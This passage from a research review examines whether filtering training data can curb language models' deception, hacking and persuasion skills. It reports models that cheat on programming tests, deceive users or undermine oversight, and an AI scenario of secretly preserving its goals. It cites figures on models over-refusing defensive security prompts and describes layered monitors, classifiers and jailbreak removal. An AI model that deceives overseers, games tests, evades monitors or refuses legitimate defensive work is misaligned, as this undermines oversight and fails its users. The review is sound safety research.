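These numbers measure broad misalignment, of which deception is only one part. The main test's 44 questions cover subjects such as dangerous activities, health and what the model would do as ruler of the world, but the test has no category for lying. In a separate experiment, models trained to cheat on real programming problems showed no misalignment on the main test, yet they deceived users and undermined oversight more often. The rapid reversal was measured on the insecure-code model, so we can't infer from it how many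 examples it would take to undo a learned habit of deception.

Emergent misalignment may originate in pretraining. Wang's team found patterns in GPT-4o's activations that correspond to kinds of speaker, including one that is strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening that pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The model had presumably learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and training it on bad answers made it more likely to do so.

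In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns, some related to deception and manipulation, in four open-weight models. Steering individual patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. The team searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories of villains and domination. This helps explain why filtering out bad propensities could have such large drawbacks, since a corpus without villains would lose much of its fiction. The study didn't train a model on such a corpus, so it doesn't show that the model would be safe.

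*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have found emergent misalignment in reasoning models and in models trained to cheat for rewards. It also cites an objection that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and that experimenters should mix in harmless text. The mixtures of good and bad advice partly address this objection, but they are still small datasets on one subject, unlike a developer's usual post-training.

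### What models read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant because its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with the unfiltered pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance* as the baseline. For one model they removed text about AI in general, along with unfavourable descriptions of intelligent machines and other non-human minds. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. For two others they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose either well or badly.

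The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the rest to test whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

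| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text, and the effect carried over to the other scenarios. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows only a slight preference for good behaviour, and 51% shows essentially no preference. The experiment shows that pretraining can teach a strong preference for the aligned answer, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary writing about AI teaches a preference for the misaligned one.

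The filter still had more effect than one would expect from the conjecture in *Deep Ignorance* that ignorance doesn't help much with propensities. This may be because the filtered model knew little about how AI systems usually behave in fiction and fell back on how people usually behave. But the researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points before post-training to 25 after it, so about 70% of it remained, though this comparison is rough because the prompts changed too. The model with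 bad examples ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one, much as the models trained on some toxic text were easier to detoxify.

The good examples can be added late in training. When the researchers included half a billion tokens of them in a final billion tokens of training, 15.2% of the model's choices were misaligned after post-training without the special prompt, compared with 13.2% when they included the examples throughout. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven general tests by two to four points. Broadly positive stories about AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a friendly AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific decisions.

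The researchers combine deception with the scenarios' other subjects, including power-seeking and self-preservation, in a single score. Choosing between two described actions takes much less skill than carrying one out, so the experiment provides evidence about propensity but almost none about whether the models could deceive anyone. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

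The improvement may also not withstand deliberate retraining. It survived further training on harmless material but did not protect the models against emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful data. Someone with the weights of such a model could probably still make it misbehave by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples.

Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers still think filters could help withhold technical facts, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, but they did not test this.

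## What would models lose if these skills were removed?

Some of the skills that make a model dangerous also make it useful to people who deal with harm. A malware analyst needs to understand how malware works, and a moderator has to recognise abuse. Critics of filtering therefore argue that a model needs knowledge of harmful content to refuse, recognise or counter it.

How much a model needs to know about a threat depends on the task. To refuse a question about nerve gas, it only needs to recognise the subject. Recognising a fraudulent email is harder, because honest emails on the same subject look similar. Countering an attack, for instance by repairing the flaw an intruder used, takes much of the intruder's knowledge. A filtered model might therefore refuse harmful requests well but be useless for repairing such flaws.

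### Recognising toxic text

The best-known measurement comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a corpus of web pages, after removing documents that an automatic scorer rated as toxic. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it could tell the two apart. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

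| Share of the corpus kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | -0.7% | 0.0% |
| 94.9% | -0.9% | -9.0% |
| 85.8% | -1.6% | -23.8% |
| 75.8% | -1.8% | -35.0% |
| 60.8% | -5.2% | -52.1% |

Removing about a quarter of the corpus cut toxic output by a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%, which many developers would accept. The strictest filter did more damage, nearly all of it on hard cases, where moderators need the most help. Scores fell by less than two points on two of the test sets, but on two rounds of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to be difficult for classifiers, they fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6.

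The strictest filter also left the model with much less text, but that probably isn't the main reason it became worse at recognizing toxicity. Removing over half of C4 for low quality improved recognition, and so did removing the least toxic 8% of documents. Li and colleagues also found that toxicity detection improved steadily as they raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%.

All of Longpre's models saw labelled toxic text during fine-tuning, but the one trained on heavily filtered data was still worse at recognising toxic text. A developer who filters heavily therefore can't count on a short period of fine-tuning to restore all of that ability.

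### Refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford got a seemingly opposite result with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to answer general instructions normally but give one-sentence refusals to health questions that people commonly type into search engines. They repeated the training with three random seeds, gave the models new prompts of both kinds, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which answers were refusals.

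Of the three filtered models, the one trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it hardly ever refused general instructions by mistake. But the model trained with loss masking, in which medical tokens stay in the input but the model doesn't learn to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had barely learned to tell them apart.

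Rathi and Radford think the successful model had an easy task because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. The loss-masking result fits this explanation, since that model had processed the medical words as context and they were presumably more familiar to it. The explanation fits the document-filtered model less well, because many medical words should have been unfamiliar to that model too.

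If the explanation is right, filtering can help a model refuse medical questions and still make it worse at recognising toxicity. Insults are mostly made of ordinary words, so a model trained on polite text has seen nearly all of those words and can't use unfamiliarity as a clue. The two studies also agree more than they seem to, because Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents, and the document filter did badly in the medical experiment too.

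The advantage in refusing may disappear with more thorough training. The other model refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, so the unfiltered model refused at most half the time and had learned the rule poorly. In Maini's experiments, by contrast, nearly every model refused nearly everything after refusal training, regardless of what it had been trained on before.

Rathi and Radford also tested what the filtered models had lost by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers for the filtered models were only marginally worse than those for the unfiltered one at telling medical tokens from other tokens, and the gap closed as the models grew. They were much worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The researchers conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed subject. A filtered model could learn to refuse all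 medical questions, but it would struggle to answer questions about migraine while refusing questions about spreading a virus.

### Recognising harm without producing it

A model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise harm, according to Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models, meaning models whose refusals they had bypassed, and scored each weight $w$ by

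$$I(w)=w\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on those answers. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(w)$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answers. The team set the most negative ones to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. That was between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

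The altered models gave far fewer usable answers to harmful requests, even under attacks that prevented them from refusing. They could still mostly tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones. Altering weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend partly on the same weights.

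This is good evidence that recognition and production don't always go together, but the knowledge was still in the model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some only looked harmful and contained nothing usable. The team couldn't use the same method to separate factual knowledge from other abilities. The method therefore seems to preserve recognition because it leaves the facts in place, which is also why retraining undoes it. Filtering lasts longer, but it removes facts that recognition may need. No experiment seems to have produced a model that keeps full recognition and also withstands retraining.

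The altered models also often refused to explain or classify harmful requests until the researchers began the answer for them, and they refused harmless questions about money more often. Someone using such a model for moderation would run into these refusals constantly. The clean separation appeared mainly in models that had been trained in refusal and preferences, so a raw pretrained model might not have it.

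### Security work

Defending a network is much harder than recognising that a request is about hacking, and defenders need to discuss attacks in detail. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse such discussions. It used 2,390 legitimate prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers too vague to use.

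The models refused most often when the work was closest to attacking. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against intruders, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

A keyword filter on training text would have the same trouble, because the manuals defenders read are full of these words. A filter that went by meaning might not do much better. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals only slightly better than chance from the presence of attack terms and claims of authorization, but far more accurately from a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning. Defensive prompts are close in meaning to attacks, and the models seem to have been reacting to that closeness.

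The study also found that saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) made refusal more likely. Prompts that combined such a claim with attack terms were refused most often, at 50%, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such prompts. All these figures measure willingness to answer. When the researchers reworded the prompts that mentioned authorization, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A defender can't reword a question to get knowledge the model lacks, so removing the knowledge would probably hurt defenders more than refusals do.

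The clearest measurement of lost defensive knowledge comes from an unlearning experiment by the WMDP team. Removing attack knowledge also greatly reduced the model's score on an ordinary computer security exam. But the exam was multiple-choice, and the unlearning method was imprecise.

Withholding practice at attacks seems to harm defenders less. Opus 5 crashed almost as many programs as Mythos 5 but produced far fewer full exploits, so models apparently keep much of their ability to find flaws without that practice. Epoch AI's assessment suggests they are more likely to get worse at telling real flaws from false alarms.

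It has been argued, but not shown, that removing hacking skills would make models worse at patching and secure coding. Moonshot's comparison covered only hacking, so it didn't test this. Secure coding may suffer less than patching, because a programmer can copy a safe habit from good code without knowing which attack it prevents, and a model could presumably do the same. Someone patching a program has to see what is wrong with code that appears to work, which is easier if they know how someone would break it.

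The WMDP team's idea of keeping an unrestricted model for approved professionals would also work with filtering. According to Rathi and Radford, the developer wouldn't need to train that model from scratch, because it could train the missing material back into the filtered model fairly efficiently, though doing this would still be quite expensive for an attacker. The developer's advantage over an attacker would probably be smaller in security, where so much of the material is public.

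### Scams, manipulation and lies

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training a model on fewer scams, less propaganda or fewer lies makes it worse at spotting them. The closest evidence comes from research on toxicity, which is probably a better guide than research on medicine because scams, like toxic text, use ordinary words.

Suppose a tenant gets an email, apparently from her landlord, asking her to pay next month's rent into a new account, and nothing in the wording is odd. A model that has read about this kind of fraud can tell her to call the landlord on the number she already has, while one that hasn't may help her set up the payment. If the toxicity results carry over, light filtering would barely affect a model's ability to spot obvious scams, and heavy filtering would mostly weaken its ability to spot subtle ones like this.

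Checking a claim, by contrast, requires something to check it against. The model that judged agents' reports in the AgentDecept study had a log, and the one that rated claims in the 2025 persuasion experiments had web search. Neither task depends mainly on having read many lies. A model trained without deceptive text might still be good at checking claims but worse at noticing when one needs checking. That would be a serious loss, because the 2026 persuasion study found that people are poor at noticing this themselves.

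Once a model has seen enough examples of something, more examples may do less to improve its ability to recognize it. Rathi and Radford tested this by accident while building their medical classifier, when they retrained its underlying language model on a mixture in which half the tokens came from biomedical papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier's score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of text and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The original corpus evidently contained enough medicine already. If scams work the same way, a developer could remove some of the examples without making the model much worse at recognizing scams, but the remaining examples would still teach it how to write them.

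The classifier could also limit the loss. To filter a subject out of the training data, a developer first needs a model that recognises it, and the developer can keep using that model afterwards. A company could give the classifier to banks and moderators even if its chatbot had never been trained on scams. But a classifier only labels text, so it couldn't explain to the tenant what was wrong with the email or suggest what to do next.

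Books would be a large part of what is lost by filtering for manipulation or lies, since novels are full of both. In the Pile, another corpus that Longpre and colleagues used, the books were also the most toxic part. Removing them took out 7% of the text and lowered toxicity recognition by 1.3% and average question-answering performance by 2.7%. The strictest toxicity filter on that corpus removed 40% of the text and lowered toxicity recognition by about twice as much as removing the books did. Nobody measured the effect on recognising lies, but fiction is one of the few kinds of text that regularly show a liar's plan alongside what the victim believes.

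A similar problem arises with text about deceptive AI. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that its filtered model probably lacked knowledge of what makes deceptive behaviour by an AI harmful, because its training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The paper suggests that it may work best to combine more examples of good behaviour, added context around existing discussions of misalignment, and filtering out only especially harmful material. It doesn't test whether the filtered model was worse at detecting deception, but such a model would probably be a poor monitor of other AI systems, since monitoring requires knowledge of what to look for.

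Developers may be able to reduce a model's tendency to misbehave without removing any of its knowledge. Orgad and colleagues also looked for the weights behind emergent misalignment, and set them to zero before fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved less on other subjects. The experiment didn't measure deception separately or test whether the models could still recognise it.

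### Censorship

Filters can also remove information that people have a right to know. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for making models safe work equally well no matter who decides what counts as harmful. They call the use of a method misuse only when it violates human rights such as free expression, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone who uses the model.

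Part of their evidence is a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove problematic information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Western models have also given censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had shaped the Chinese text they were trained on.

Ball and Hackemann rate pretraining filtering as the most demanding method to misuse, because it requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing power. They also consider it the deepest in effect. Some people see jailbreaks as a way to protect freedom, like the VPNs that get around internet blocks. Jailbreaks don't work against filtering, because no prompt can bring out what a model never learned. Safety researchers want models to resist retraining, but that resistance would be just as useful to a censor.

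The objection applies most strongly to persuasion. A filter for manipulative political writing would have to judge arguments and viewpoints, so a censor could turn it against the opposition by changing the labels, which wouldn't be possible with a list of virology terms. Even an honest version would deprive lawful users of some help, such as a small campaign that can't afford a speechwriter. Nobody has built such a filter, so how much they would lose is debatable.

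The strongest reply that Ball and Hackemann consider is that censors don't need these methods, because a state can ban foreign models. They note that Western models are unavailable in China. The other reply they consider, that laws and courts prevent abuse, holds only where the courts are independent, and they point out that American free-speech law may even protect a company that slants its own model.

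The first reply is right about how much power censors already have, but unlike a ban, a gap in a model's knowledge is invisible. The biology experiments suggest that a user could get around the gap by pasting in an account of the missing event, but only if she had heard of it. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, but they call for developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also call for competition between models and for broader tests of what a model leaves out, since the existing tests cover narrow subjects such as Chinese censorship or historical figures. A developer who filtered out persuasive text could use these broader tests to check whether the model had also lost political knowledge.

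## How do developers classify and restrict these skills?

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities could cause severe harm and what precautions the company will take once a model has them. All the main frameworks cover biological weapons, but they differ on hacking, persuasion and deception.

This section compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the EU, developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts led the drafting of its safety chapter. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU code and a California law.

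| Text | Offensive security | Persuasion and manipulation | Deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked, with two thresholds | Left out | Research category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Named risk, no tiers | Part of the loss-of-control tiers |
| Google | One critical level | One critical level, marked exploratory | A lower level, for stealth |
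| Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned systems |
| EU code | Named risk | Named risk | Part of loss of control |

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025. It now tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable by tests and have a plausible route to harm. That harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

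OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI instead handles them through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

It is unclear from the quoted reason which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion is more likely to fail the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible than the one on measurement, because a campaign takes weeks or months and its opponents can answer it. Researchers have now measured persuasion on tens of thousands of people, so measurement is probably not the obstacle.

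thezvi accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He points to the threshold for Critical risk in the framework's first version, which was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A model that could do that would be extremely dangerous. Nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to that. But that is a reason to expect that no model will cross the threshold soon. It is a poor reason for removing the threshold, which costs little to keep apart from the testing.

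Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The 2026 text calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Like OpenAI, Google says that such harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses these points to argue against very expensive protection for the model's weights but, unlike OpenAI, still tracks the ability. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company has developed tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that these measure how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it.

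Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave the reason that the field did not yet understand the ability well enough to support a commitment. The 2026 version gives only the general reason that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects.

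CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU code requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. They must repeat the assessment and add safeguards until each risk is acceptable. The code's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights and democracy as well as health and safety, so a risk can qualify even if it wouldn't kill many people.

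Persuasion therefore returned to OpenAI's commitments in May 2026, when the company published its governance framework. The framework counts influence operations and election interference as harmful manipulation. It also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it sets no tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI considers monitoring after release more effective than testing before it.

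OpenAI has a point, because a message to one voter looks much the same whether a volunteer or a network of fake accounts sends it, and only the pattern of use reveals the network. But monitoring works only on a service the company runs. OpenAI also has no tiers for manipulative ability, so it has not named a level at which it would hold a model back.

### Thresholds for hacking and deception

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. A High model needs safeguards before release, and OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until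 it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's main reason is that automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It adds that a model able to break through sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. This is close to O'Brien's argument for removing hacking knowledge, but OpenAI uses safeguards instead.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, the higher threshold, in its Astra model. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is also rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

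Google's critical level for hacking covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Google expects automated defence to limit the damage if someone steals such a model, so it recommends only moderately strict security for the weights.

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. The company has since introduced tiered access, and it restricts its Mythos models because of their hacking skill. Oddly, hacking is not among the four thresholds in its current policy, so Anthropic could loosen the restrictions without crossing or rewriting any threshold.

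On deception, the company frameworks mostly address the risk that a model will mislead the people supervising it. OpenAI's research category "Undermining Safeguards" covers both the ability and the propensity to do this. If a model has High or Critical ability in a tracked area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would work despite any such deception it has found. In the governance framework, deception helps define the loss-of-control tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives only when heavily prompted in narrow situations, while one in the highest can evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect.

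Google sets its stealth level at the point where it can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. Beyond that point, it periodically assesses the risk, considering both what the model can do and what it tends to do. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models won't carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Developers can support this argument with evidence that a model couldn't carry out such sabotage unnoticed, or that it has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

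As models improve, developers will find it harder to show that a model is unable to deceive, so they will have to rely more on evidence about its propensity to deceive. That evidence is harder to trust. Opus 5 misled nobody in the AgentDecept tests of office work, but a model that behaves well there could still mislead its supervisors when more is at stake. Anthropic notes that future models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

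### Restricting access

A company can leave a skill in the model and control who uses it. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and only Fable 5 is open to the public. Both have the same knowledge of hacking, so a vetted customer can get access to it without further training of the model.

Developers can also allow one part of a skill and block another. Opus 5's safeguards let users look for flaws in source code but block the generation of exploits, so programmers can check their own code but can't have the model write an exploit to confirm a suspected flaw. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

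These restrictions depend on software and staff outside the model. Anthropic (2026) includes a description, first published in 2024, of a planned system with four layers, designed mainly with chemical and biological weapons in mind:

1. Access controls match the safeguards to the user. To get them relaxed, an organisation has to show that it is trustworthy and that its purpose is beneficial.

2. Classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content, check each request and each answer. The one that reads answers updates its score as the main model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

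3. Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

4. A response team looks for new ways around the safeguards and updates the classifiers.

Such systems require substantial extra computing, which Constantin puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. But a company can tighten or relax a classifier within days, whereas filtering the training data again means training a new model.

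The same approach works less well for persuasion. A classifier can recognise a request for an exploit from its content, but a request for a persuasive speech usually looks harmless, and most of them are harmless. OpenAI therefore relies more on usage rules and investigations of whole campaigns.

Vetting users does even less to prevent deception, because the danger may come from the model itself. A model that misreports its work will mislead a trusted hospital as readily as a criminal, and it may also mislead its developer. The main safeguards are training the model to be honest and monitoring it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI made honesty and transparency one of five core values in its Model Spec in October 2026, though the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier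 AI risk* (2026) describes checking how reliably monitors can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

### Why published weights are different

None of these access controls carries over to published weights, because the classifier is a separate program on the company's servers and the vetting applies to a customer's account. The company also can't see what people do with a model they download. If Anthropic published the weights behind Fable 5, it would therefore also be publishing Mythos 5. Refusals do come with the weights, but in its worst-case training of gpt-oss, OpenAI almost eliminated them with a short additional stage.

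Google warns in its framework that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. It would still allow a release if it judged the benefits greater than the risks. Google also reasons that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. By that reasoning, a single open release of a very capable model could weaken the case for restricting all the others.

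The frameworks could also require more testing of models after retraining. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the updated Preparedness Framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI still ran such tests on gpt-oss a few months later. They are among the most informative tests a developer can run on an open-weight model, because they measure the model a determined user could make.

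### Confining a subject to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method between removal and restriction, in which the model learns a dangerous subject but stores it in parameters that the developer can later delete. In ordinary training, every text can change every parameter. The gradient, a list with one number per parameter, gives the direction and relative size of each change. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient, depending on the text, so researchers can choose which parameters each text changes.

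Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a successor, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Suppose the subject is biology, and call the reserved parameters $\theta_{\text{bio}}$ and all the others $\theta_{\text{rest}}$. When the model trains on a text labelled as biology, it uses all its parameters to predict the next token, but only the reserved ones change:

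$$\theta_{\text{bio}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{bio}}-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{bio}}}\mathcal{L},\qquad\theta_{\text{rest}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that text and $\eta$ is the learning rate. On text labelled as harmless, the researchers switch off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual. After training, they set $\theta_{\text{bio}}$ to zero, which deletes whatever those parameters had learned.

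The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With selective gradient masking, the reserved parameters already handle biology, so they tend to absorb much of what the unlabelled article teaches. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove one language from a model trained on synthetic stories in two languages, deliberately leaving some of that language's text unlabelled. Their method balanced forgetting that language and retaining the rest better than either filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing.

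They then trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. At the same level of general knowledge, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. Bringing its loss on biology back to that of an ordinary model took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after unlearning with RMU.

The sevenfold improvement over RMU is real, but RMU is a low baseline because retraining reverses it quickly. Token filtering had a larger advantage over RMU in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, though the comparison is rough because the subjects and models differed. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, but their result is less likely than the PubMed result to reflect format alone, because a model trained on the rest of Wikipedia has already learned the format of its articles.

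The model also learns other subjects a little less efficiently, so it needs a few percent more training compute to predict them as well as an ordinary model does. The larger uncertainty is whether the results hold for models hundreds of times bigger and for dangerous knowledge rather than general biology. As with filtering, a user could still supply the missing facts in the prompt.

If the method works at scale, one training run could produce two models. A company could keep the complete version for vetted customers and publish a second version with the reserved parameters deleted. The two would differ in their weights, unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

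### Could a diffuse skill be confined?

For offensive security, the method might work on catalogues of flaws, manuals for attack tools and explanations of exploits. It would presumably work less well on the programming and debugging skills an attacker also needs, because a developer would label ordinary code as harmless and the rest of the model would still learn from it.

Persuasion would be even harder to isolate this way. If a developer labelled speeches, advertisements and opinion columns as persuasion and sent their gradients to the reserved parameters, the rest of the model would still learn relevant facts, and how to explain them, from news and textbooks, as it would with filtering. Deleting the reserved parameters might remove the style of a speechwriter but leave the model nearly as persuasive. If the developer labelled news and textbooks as persuasion too, much of the model's general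 knowledge would end up in the reserved parameters, and deleting them would ruin the model.

The reserved parameters tend to absorb unlabelled text, which might help a little. If persuasive writing has features that news reports lack, those parameters could pick them up even in text nobody thought to label. But that would work only if the model represents persuasion separately from explanation, and no one appears to have tested it. A small trial could start with something narrower, such as the style of fraudulent investment offers, and check with human readers whether deleting those parameters made the model less convincing.

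Confinement might work better for the propensity to deceive than for the ability to deceive, which an honest model also needs. Cloud and colleagues also used gradient routing to train separate parts of a simple grid-world agent to pursue different goals, and could then control which goal it followed. This suggests that the method can separate behaviours as well as subjects. A developer would still need examples labelled as deceptive. The agent also had only two goals, whereas a language model can mislead people in many ways.
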